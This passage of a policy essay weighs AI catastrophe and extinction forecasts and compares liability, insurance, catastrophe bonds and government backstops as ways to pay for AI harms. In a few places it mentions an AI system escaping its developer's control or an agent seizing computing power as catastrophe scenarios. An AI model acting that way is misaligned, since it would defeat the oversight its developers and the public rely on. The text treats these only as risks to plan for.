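The best-known forecasts concern a much worse outcome, human extinction. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, while a quarter of superforecasters gave more than 1% and another quarter gave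 very close to zero.

Spread evenly over 78 years, the medians come to about 0.04% a year for the AI experts and 0.005% for the superforecasters. Both are far below the break-even figure of 0.5%, but that figure was for a $10 trillion loss. Smaller catastrophes are presumably more likely than extinction, so this comparison doesn't show that ordinary harms dominate.

Extinction would also cost much more than $10 trillion. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at only $1 million gives a loss of $8,000 trillion, for which the break-even probability is about 0.0006% a year. The median estimate from the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, is roughly eight times that and implies an expected loss of about $390 billion a year. That would make extinction the larger harm, though the estimates nearest zero might not. Counting future generations would lower the break-even probability further.

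These forecasts date from before companies widely used AI agents, and long before the incidents of 2026, so a forecaster with the same general outlook might give a higher or lower number today. The results still show how widely informed people disagreed after months of trying to persuade one another. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, few forecasters changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others.

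When probabilities range this widely, it is also unclear which average to use. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay competition entry, Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI system. Bates argues that means are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

This is a good reason to publish the whole range, but expected loss depends on the mean. Suppose a government thinks the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe is equally likely to be one in a hundred or one in a million. The mean is about 0.5%, which gives an expected loss of $50 billion a year. The geometric mean, midway between the two in orders of magnitude, is 0.01%, which would give $1 billion. A government that used the second figure would ignore most of the loss it expects. The wide range is also a reason to pay for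 research, because learning which probability is right would change the decision.

### Should such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction. They consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can infer it from similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. A forecaster can also deduce it from a reliable model. Astronomers do something like this for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. The third way is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork when neither past events nor a model supports it.

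The asteroid example also helps explain why the cyber estimates deserve more weight than forecasts of extinction. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate from small attacks to large ones, which at least involve the same software, companies and criminals. Forecasts of extinction can't be made this way because there is no record of smaller events of the same kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting other events can't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare catastrophes are accurate. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart might take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare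 dangers and still have an excellent record.

The claim that this kind of error is undetectable goes too far. The huge numbers arise because most of the imagined events are fairly likely, and the two forecasters disagree about only one in a hundred. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent rare events and none happened, we would have good reason to think the forecasts were too high, since the chance of that would be only about 5% if they were correct. For AI, the difficulty is finding 300 rare events similar enough to extinction for the result to be relevant, so the argument still depends on the lack of similar past events.

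Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring can add to this bias, because one common method gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. An uncertain forecaster may therefore prefer to guess too high. These reasons for bias are plausible, but they don't show how large it is.

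They object to restricting people's freedom, for example by banning the release of some models, on the basis of numbers that reasonable people can reject. They do not say governments should ignore the danger. They place the burden of proof on those who want the restrictions, and therefore say little about whether forecasts might be too low. Their principle can also count against leaving developers unrestricted, because an unrestricted developer may impose a risk on people who never agreed to bear it, as OpenAI did on Hugging Face.

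Aryeh Englander, a reader, replied most directly in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He wrote that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or likely to increase it. They want policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and he thinks they should want those policies to work if the risk is high, too. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that governments should prepare for dangers that are not yet immediate.

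*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in policy. According to a summary attached to it, stating beliefs as probabilities lets people track who predicts AI progress well, and complements tools such as scenario planning. The argument about tracking is strong for forecasts of the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider useful, but weak for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because nobody can check them in time.

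The stronger defence of probabilities is that governments can't avoid relying on them. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a fifth. The rule reduces expected losses by more than it costs if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. A minister who rejects the rule because it costs too much is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if nobody has written down a number. Writing one down lets critics see the assumption, though it may also give a guess more authority than it deserves.

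### Weitzman and Nordhaus

Economists had a similar dispute about climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem. It states that under certain conditions the expected loss from an extreme event is infinite, however unlikely the event is, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Chen and colleagues mention the theorem as an example of how heavy tails undermine standard economic reasoning.

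The theorem assumes a heavy tail, which can arise simply because people have too little data to know how quickly extreme outcomes become rare. It also assumes that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people become poorer. In a common version, someone with a tenth of today's income values an extra dollar 100 times as much, and someone with a hundredth values it 10,000 times as much.

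A simplified example shows how the two work together. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that leaves people with some fraction of their present income, and every fraction between zero and one is equally likely. Without a catastrophe, their income stays the same. How much should society pay today, ignoring interest, to guarantee them one extra dollar afterwards? The answer depends on the lowest income that people could be left with:

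- If it is 1% of today's income, the extra dollar is worth about $1.20.
- If it is 0.01%, the extra dollar is worth about $21.
- If it is 0.0001%, the extra dollar is worth about $2,000.
- If there is no lower limit, the extra dollar is worth an infinite amount.

The probability of the catastrophe is the same in each case. The result depends almost entirely on a minimum income that nobody has observed and that may make little sense, since people would die long before their incomes fell so far. Weitzman knew that nobody would pay an infinite amount. He suggested that the value society puts on its own survival could set a limit, but the conclusion would then depend heavily on that value.

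The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in a 2009 paper and again in 2011. He accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about economists' choice of probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. If the tail is thin enough, or if the value of an extra dollar doesn't rise without bound, the expected loss is finite and economists can compare costs and benefits as usual.

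Weitzman's argument is a good reason not to rely on past incidents alone when estimating the expected harm from AI, because most of that harm could come from events missing from the data. I think Nordhaus is more persuasive about how to decide, though, because a government with one budget must still compare AI with pandemics and asteroids, so the mere possibility of an extreme event shouldn't decide everything. But the expected loss from catastrophes can be finite and still exceed all ordinary harms combined.

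### The harm that policy can reduce

The sceptics' best reply is that even if catastrophes account for most of the expected harm, policy should target the harms it can reduce most, which may be smaller ones. Suppose online fraud costs $20 billion a year, and spending $1 billion on payment checks would prevent a fifth of it, saving $4 billion. Suppose also that the $10 trillion catastrophe has a yearly chance of 0.5%, for an expected loss of $50 billion, and that a $1 billion licensing scheme would cut that chance by a hundredth, to 0.495%, saving only $0.5 billion. The payment checks are then the better use of money, even though the catastrophe has the larger expected loss.

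The result reverses if licensing would reduce the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, which would save $5 billion. Governments therefore need to estimate the effect of each policy as well as the size of each danger. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, people would probably try to divert it, so a forecast of the chance of impact that included their efforts might be low. That would not mean the efforts were unnecessary. People who forecast AI catastrophe seldom specify how much preventive effort they assume.

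*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives a reason to expect larger gains from policies aimed at catastrophe. Companies already have commercial reasons to prevent small harms and product accidents, because customers leave and victims sue. Insurance therefore has less room to reduce these harms than to reduce catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, where market pressure is weaker and managers are more likely to underestimate the danger. This is a theoretical argument about insurance, but the same reasoning applies to other policies. The first precautions against a neglected danger may be cheap and effective, whereas banks have fought fraud for a long time and have probably already taken the easiest precautions.

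A policy meant to reduce catastrophic risk could also increase it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies could make society more fragile. They call for stronger evidence when a measure acts before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, and for the strongest evidence when it does all three. This standard is sensible for burdensome restrictions, but waiting for a potentially irreversible harm to occur would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to prevent it.

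Governments can adopt some measures without agreeing on the probability of extinction. *AI as Normal Technology* lists policies that would help however AI develops, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections, requirements to report harmful incidents, and more technical expertise in government. Some of these would also produce better evidence about how likely extinction is.

But the essay also recommends, more cautiously, making powerful models widely available, including through open release. It acknowledges that this could help defenders if AI is a normal technology, and make a superintelligent system harder to control if AI is not. It recommends proceeding while staying ready to change course. That is reasonable if the danger becomes visible early enough, but nobody can recall an openly released model once people have copied it. A government deciding whether to allow the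 release therefore has to judge how likely loss of control is, even without a reliable estimate.

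## Which legal and financial tools fit which harms

When a robotic lawnmower injures a child, the family can show what the injury cost, and the manufacturer or its insurer can usually pay. Deciding who should pay doesn't require estimating the chance of human extinction. The ordinary industrial tools work well for this kind of harm, and the European Union has recently adapted one of them to AI.

### Product liability

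The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive extends the definition of a product to software. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

*Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a guide by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, describes changes that would help the child's family. Suppose the mower stopped recognising children after the manufacturer sent it a software update. The manufacturer is liable for defects that come from updates under its control, and for what an AI system learns after the sale while still under its control. The family can't inspect the software, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its evidence. The court can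 presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so companies such as Wolf River Electric and Hugging Face could not use it. Individuals can claim for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged property, and for lost data that they don't use only for work. A European family in the Raines' position could sue over a chatbot but would have to show that it was defective.

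Manufacturers still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. Frontier AI developers may invoke it frequently, because it is often hard to predict what a new model will do. But the test covers the whole period in which the product is under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers would have to keep up with new research on the model's faults.

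Each member state must also write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that in June 2026 only Hungary had done so. By the autumn Croatia had finished too and 12 states had started, but the other 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland. In a state that misses the deadline, victims may at first have to rely on older law. The national versions will also differ somewhat, as in Finland and Sweden, which have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect and so made it easier for victims to meet.

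Some lawyers expect little from the reform. CSIS quotes Andrea Bertolini, a professor of private law, who says the reform "leaves intact the substantive limitations" that made the 1985 directive largely ineffective. Victims brought few cases under that directive and won fewer. Most relied on national law instead. The European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

American courts could reach similar results by developing existing law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes adding a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. Product liability law already has such a doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect when a product fails in a way that sound products normally don't. Ramakrishnan also wants courts to compensate some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

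Stricter liability does not always benefit the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it duplicates insurance people already have. When a company adds the cost of its liability insurance to a product's price, a customer with health insurance pays twice for injury cover. If stricter liability adds $30 a year to the price but prevents only $10 of injuries, and the customer's own insurance would have paid for most of the rest, the customer is probably worse off.

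These disputes are about how to improve a system that basically works. The tools fail more seriously when the defendant can't pay.

### When the damage exceeds the firm

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this judgment-proof problem in 1986. Take a developer worth $100 billion with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only

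0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

A precaution that halved the chance of disaster would save society $5 billion in expected damage but the developer only $0.5 billion. If the precaution cost $0.8 billion, a developer that cared only about money wouldn't take it.

Strict liability makes this problem worse than negligence does. A strictly liable developer that takes the precaution still has to pay if the disaster happens, so it spends $0.8 billion to save $0.5 billion. Under negligence, the same precaution protects it from the whole $1 billion. But negligence works only if courts know which precautions to demand, and nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model. If the precaution costs $2 billion, neither rule gives the developer a financial reason to take it, although society would still gain $3 billion.

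The proposed repairs try to make developers bear more of the missing $9 billion, or to find somebody else who can pay it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to collect some of the damages for a disaster before it happens, while the developer can still pay. Courts normally award punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would expand them so that a developer responsible for a near miss also pays for the catastrophe it risked, according to Trout and colleagues, including Weil himself.

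For example, imagine a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected cost of $1 billion. The same flaw has a 10% chance of first causing an accident that does $50 million of damage. If the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer's expected payment is

0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion,

which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe. The developer now has a financial reason to fix the flaw, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

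The court has to estimate a probability on which experts disagree widely. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe was one in a million, the right award falls from $10 billion to $100 million. The $10 billion award is also 200 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

Large awards could also encourage secrecy. A company that expected to owe billions for each near miss might search its records less carefully than OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Weil's proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first. If the flaw had only a 0.1% chance of causing one, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the developer again could not pay.

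I think the proposal is strongest where a developer clearly ignored a known danger and the near miss shows how the catastrophe could have happened. It would be much harder to apply to an accident whose connection to a larger disaster is speculative. Insurers would also find it harder to cover liability that depends on estimates of that connection, which is why some scholars would limit or abolish punitive damages in these cases.

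### Compulsory insurance with a cap

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a system modelled on nuclear power. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would have three features:

- It would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.
- It would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, and not the firms that used its model or supplied its computers.
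- It would be limited, with a cap well above what the developer itself could pay.

Developers would have to buy insurance for this liability. Trout thinks the companies that succeed in a race are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they take risks that others avoid. A premium makes such a company pay every year for a risk it might otherwise ignore. The requirement also prevents the adverse selection that can ruin a voluntary market, because careful developers have to buy insurance too.

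Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a liability cap can make them responsible for more if they are insured up to the cap. With a fully insured cap of $200 billion, the developer in the earlier example would be responsible for an expected $2 billion instead of $1 billion. Trout suggests that a much higher cap would probably lead developers to do less, without making them more careful. It would also raise premiums for a technology that may bring large benefits.

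The main difficulty is that nobody could buy this much cover. In their later report, Trout and colleagues do not expect traditional insurers and reinsurers to supply most of the cover needed for AI catastrophes. Even if a developer could buy $20 billion of insurance, it and its insurers could pay only $120 billion in total, and expected liability would rise only from $1 billion to $1.2 billion. A legal requirement to carry $200 billion would in effect ban frontier development until the government provided the rest. Compulsory insurance might still help by paying someone to inspect developers, but it would not make developers pay for most of the possible damage.

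Exclusive liability reduces some of the duplication that worries Geistfeld, because firms along the supply chain don't all need to insure against the same claim. But it could also make the firms that use a model less careful. A bank that lets an agent move money without approval may cause more of the danger than the developer does. Trout answers that developers are usually better placed to prevent accidents, especially as systems become more autonomous. The law can also let developers recover money from a careless customer, since exclusivity normally restricts only whom victims may sue.

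The definition of a critical occurrence would also cause disputes. Trout suggests criteria such as the size of the loss, the type of technical failure and damage to critical infrastructure. Catastrophes that almost happened are harder to identify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of similar disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity should require.

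### Spreading losses among developers and investors

If insurers can't provide enough coverage, developers could insure each other through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Suppose five developers each contribute $4 billion. The mutual could then pay for $20 billion of damage caused by any one of them, five times what that developer contributed. Each developer would also have a strong reason to check that the others are careful, because its own money would be at stake.

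American nuclear operators have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and shares good practice. Trout describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute shared the warnings with the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

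AI developers would find this kind of cooperation harder because they compete intensely and would not want a rival's engineers to study their models. An agreement on safety could also become an agreement to limit competition. An AI disaster would probably reduce the value of every developer at once, so the members might be least able to contribute when the mutual needed money. The nuclear precedent is also imperfect because the nuclear mutual does not cover harm to the public. A separate insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, has a monopoly on that cover.

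Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article for the magazine AI Frontiers, propose that developers use them as follows:

1. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly return.
3. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the company uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage.
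4. If no catastrophe happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

Developers with better safety ratings would pay less. Reti and Weil assume investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a 10% to 14% return for taking the risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. The developers would pay five to seven times the expected payout.

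That is a high price for little cover. Even $500 million is only a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement and 0.5% of the losses from a $100 billion disaster. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but that would still cover only a small part of the worst losses.

Investors like bonds that cover hurricanes partly because a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably lower AI share prices, so investors in bonds that cover one could lose money on their bonds and their shares at once. Reti and Weil suggest that some would protect themselves by betting against technology companies.

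The developer and the investors would also have to agree on what triggers payment. If payment depends on a court awarding damages, victims may wait years. A measurable event, such as an agent gaining control of a certain amount of computing power, allows faster payment but might happen without causing any damage. Payment could also be triggered when losses across the industry pass a threshold, but a careless developer would then share the consequences with careful ones.

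Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell the bonds could be a sign that the risk is greater than developers assume. It could equally mean that investors couldn't understand the risk. Trout and colleagues similarly object that developers know far more about their models than investors do, so somebody still has to do an expensive assessment before anyone can price the bonds sensibly. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

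### Government backstops

Governments have more money than insurers or bond investors, and they have already promised to help with some other risks. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers American nuclear accidents in layers. Private insurers provide the first layer, which Trout and colleagues put at about $500 million. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes to a second layer of about $13 billion. That figure seems to predate a 2023 inflation adjustment, which raised the maximum contribution to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion across about 95 reactors.

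Trout and colleagues assign the remaining losses to the government. But the act caps the industry's liability at the first two layers and provides only that Congress will decide what else to do, so victims of a very large accident would depend on a political decision. Other countries promise much less. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes an international system under the Paris Convention with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from other member countries, which is roughly a tenth of the American total.

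An AI version could work in the same way. CSIS reports a proposal with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. With a fund of $20 billion, losses of different sizes would fall as follows:

| Total loss | Private cover | Developers' fund | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $9.5 billion |
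| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |

Taxpayers would pay nothing for most accidents but almost four-fifths of a $100 billion disaster. The government could charge developers for this promise and require safety measures in return. Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has earned the American government a modest profit. However, no American accident has reached the second layer, so the profit is weak evidence of what a disaster would cost.

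The American terrorism insurance programme, under terms Congress set in 2019, instead has each insurer first pay losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. Once the industry's losses for the year pass $200 million, the government pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, until the industry's total reaches $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in terrorism losses would pay $200 million plus a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all, and the government would pay the other $400 million.

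Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the government can recover some of its costs from policyholders afterwards. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They and CSIS therefore prefer the nuclear model, in which the industry pays a large part of the loss before the government does.

CSIS also explains why Congress can't simply copy Price-Anderson for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, so an accident is easy to identify. But companies use AI models in millions of business processes, and one defect could harm thousands of firms that have no regulator in common. Before the government could pay, officials would have to decide which failures counted, which losses the model had caused and how to add them up. CSIS therefore wants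 Congress to define the qualifying event, the minimum loss and the responsible official in advance.

This objection applies more strongly to the losses than to the people who would pay for them. There are few frontier developers, and a government could identify them and collect their contributions more easily than it could find the victims. Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons point out that weapons are centrally controlled and cause distinct disasters. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) instead compares AI with civilian nuclear power, because the lesson it draws is about paying for accidents that exceed normal compensation. The paper acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear.

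CSIS recommends preparing a backstop but collecting incident data first. It argues that if AI proves insurable without help, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. This is too optimistic, because the promise of a backstop can make developers and insurers less careful long before anyone claims on it. A fair price for the backstop would have to account for that effect.

Some insurance scholars doubt that such a promise will be needed. CSIS cites Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. Their evidence supports this view for ordinary claims, but a market that handles those could still need help with a loss that strikes most of its customers.

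### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Many supporters of these schemes hope insurers will prevent accidents as well as pay for them, but the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt it. In their study of cyber insurance, which CSIS summarises, they found that insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover. Insurers asked customers for fairly superficial security measures and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed customers for ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks.

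A post from the Institute for Law & AI applies this kind of argument to AI. It predicts that insurers won't be able to model many of the most serious risks accurately or persuade customers to reduce them, so making developers more liable would do little for safety.

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers an explanation for why insurers reduce harm in some industries but not in others. Insurers can reduce harm only if companies are already taking too little care, for example because they can't pay for the damage they cause or are racing competitors. Insurers must then inspect companies and research risks enough to outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Whether they do depends on the customers, the risk, the type of insurer and how much insurers compete.

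Competition among insurers can make safety research unprofitable. Suppose research costing $10 million would reduce an industry's claims by $30 million. If five insurers share the market equally, one that pays for the research saves only $6 million on its own claims and loses $4 million overall. A single insurer covering the whole industry would save the full $30 million. Its customers would also find it harder to avoid inspection, because they couldn't switch to a more lenient rival.

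*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. One specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover all of these developers. A developer's own captive insurer would not meet the requirement, because the developer would then be inspecting itself.

Schwarcz and Wolff's findings fit this explanation fairly well, because cyber insurance has many competing insurers and a huge number of customers. The findings are strong evidence against relying on ordinary business insurance to make AI safer, but weaker evidence against a single insurer for a few developers. The case for such an insurer relies heavily on the example of nuclear power, where a powerful public regulator also inspects the plants. It is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety came from insurers, self-regulation or the government.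 Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the article.

A single insurer could charge too much, and if it misunderstood a danger, every developer might follow the same bad advice. Trout proposes regulating the insurer's premiums or using a mutual to address overcharging, and says that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

CSIS thinks cyber insurers failed largely because they couldn't see how secure their customers were. It wants governments to license independent organisations to test AI systems and report the results. Connecticut has passed a law to license up to five of them in a voluntary trial from July 2027, and courts will be able to consider their findings as evidence. Weil has objected that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, much as banks chose the agencies that rated risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis.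 CSIS replies that the states would license the inspectors and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they examine. These rules would help, but an inspector who is too strict could still lose customers. CSIS's report received funding from Fathom, which developed the licensing idea.

Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form. Trout and colleagues also support compulsory reporting of severe incidents. Such reports would help insurers price everyday harms, whichever side is right about catastrophes.

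### Where regulation can do better

Liability may still encourage the wrong kind of safety research. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) presents an economic model of products that can act partly on their own, such as self-driving cars. In the model, AI can cause ordinary accidents and also creates an extreme risk so large that making the company pay for all of it is impractical.

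Chen and Hua find that making companies pay more than the actual damage from ordinary accidents can be worthwhile, because it discourages them from giving AI too much autonomy, and this benefit can outweigh any harm to research. A well-designed rule can produce the right amount of autonomy and of research that reduces AI's risks in general. But it can't produce a fully efficient result when research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulations limiting the extreme risk can do better in that case.

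Suppose a company can improve the sensors in its cars, which would prevent ordinary crashes and also make a disaster less likely. Higher damages for crashes give the company more reason to make this improvement. But they give it no reason to build protection against a hacker who takes over every car at once, because that protection would not prevent any ordinary crashes. A regulator can require the company to build it.

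The same gap limits the punitive damages Weil proposes, which work only if the precautions that prevent near misses also prevent catastrophes. But Chen and Hua's theoretical result shows only that regulation can do better. A particular rule will do so only if the regulator knows which protection to require and makes companies comply.

### What the law calls a catastrophe

California and New York have passed laws on severe AI risks. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

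California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It does not mainly decide who pays for harm. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said it was "more focused on transparency" than his earlier bill, which concentrated on liability. California therefore addresses catastrophic risk partly through a tool that is ordinary in industry, the firm's own written safety plan, although the state can fine a developer for failing to publish or follow it.

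Insurers can pay for many losses that these laws would call catastrophic. They paid about $3 billion after NotPetya, and they regularly cover airliner crashes that kill more than 50 people. A single AI developer would struggle to buy $1 billion of cover today because specialist policies stop at $50 million per customer, but the insurance industry as a whole could easily absorb a loss of that size. Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover for losses above $50 billion, which is far higher than the legal threshold.

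A low legal threshold makes sense if its purpose is to make developers prepare early, because a reporting rule is of little use to victims once a loss is too large for insurers. But insurers could pay $1 billion, so supporters of special rules for AI can't use that figure as evidence that insurance has failed. Nor can opponents use insurers' ability to pay that amount as a reason to dismiss the danger.

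Some losses that are difficult to insure also fall outside the legal definition of a catastrophe. California's definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A faulty update that led thousands of banks to make bad loans could cost far more than $1 billion and overwhelm the banks' insurers, but it would probably not count as a catastrophe.
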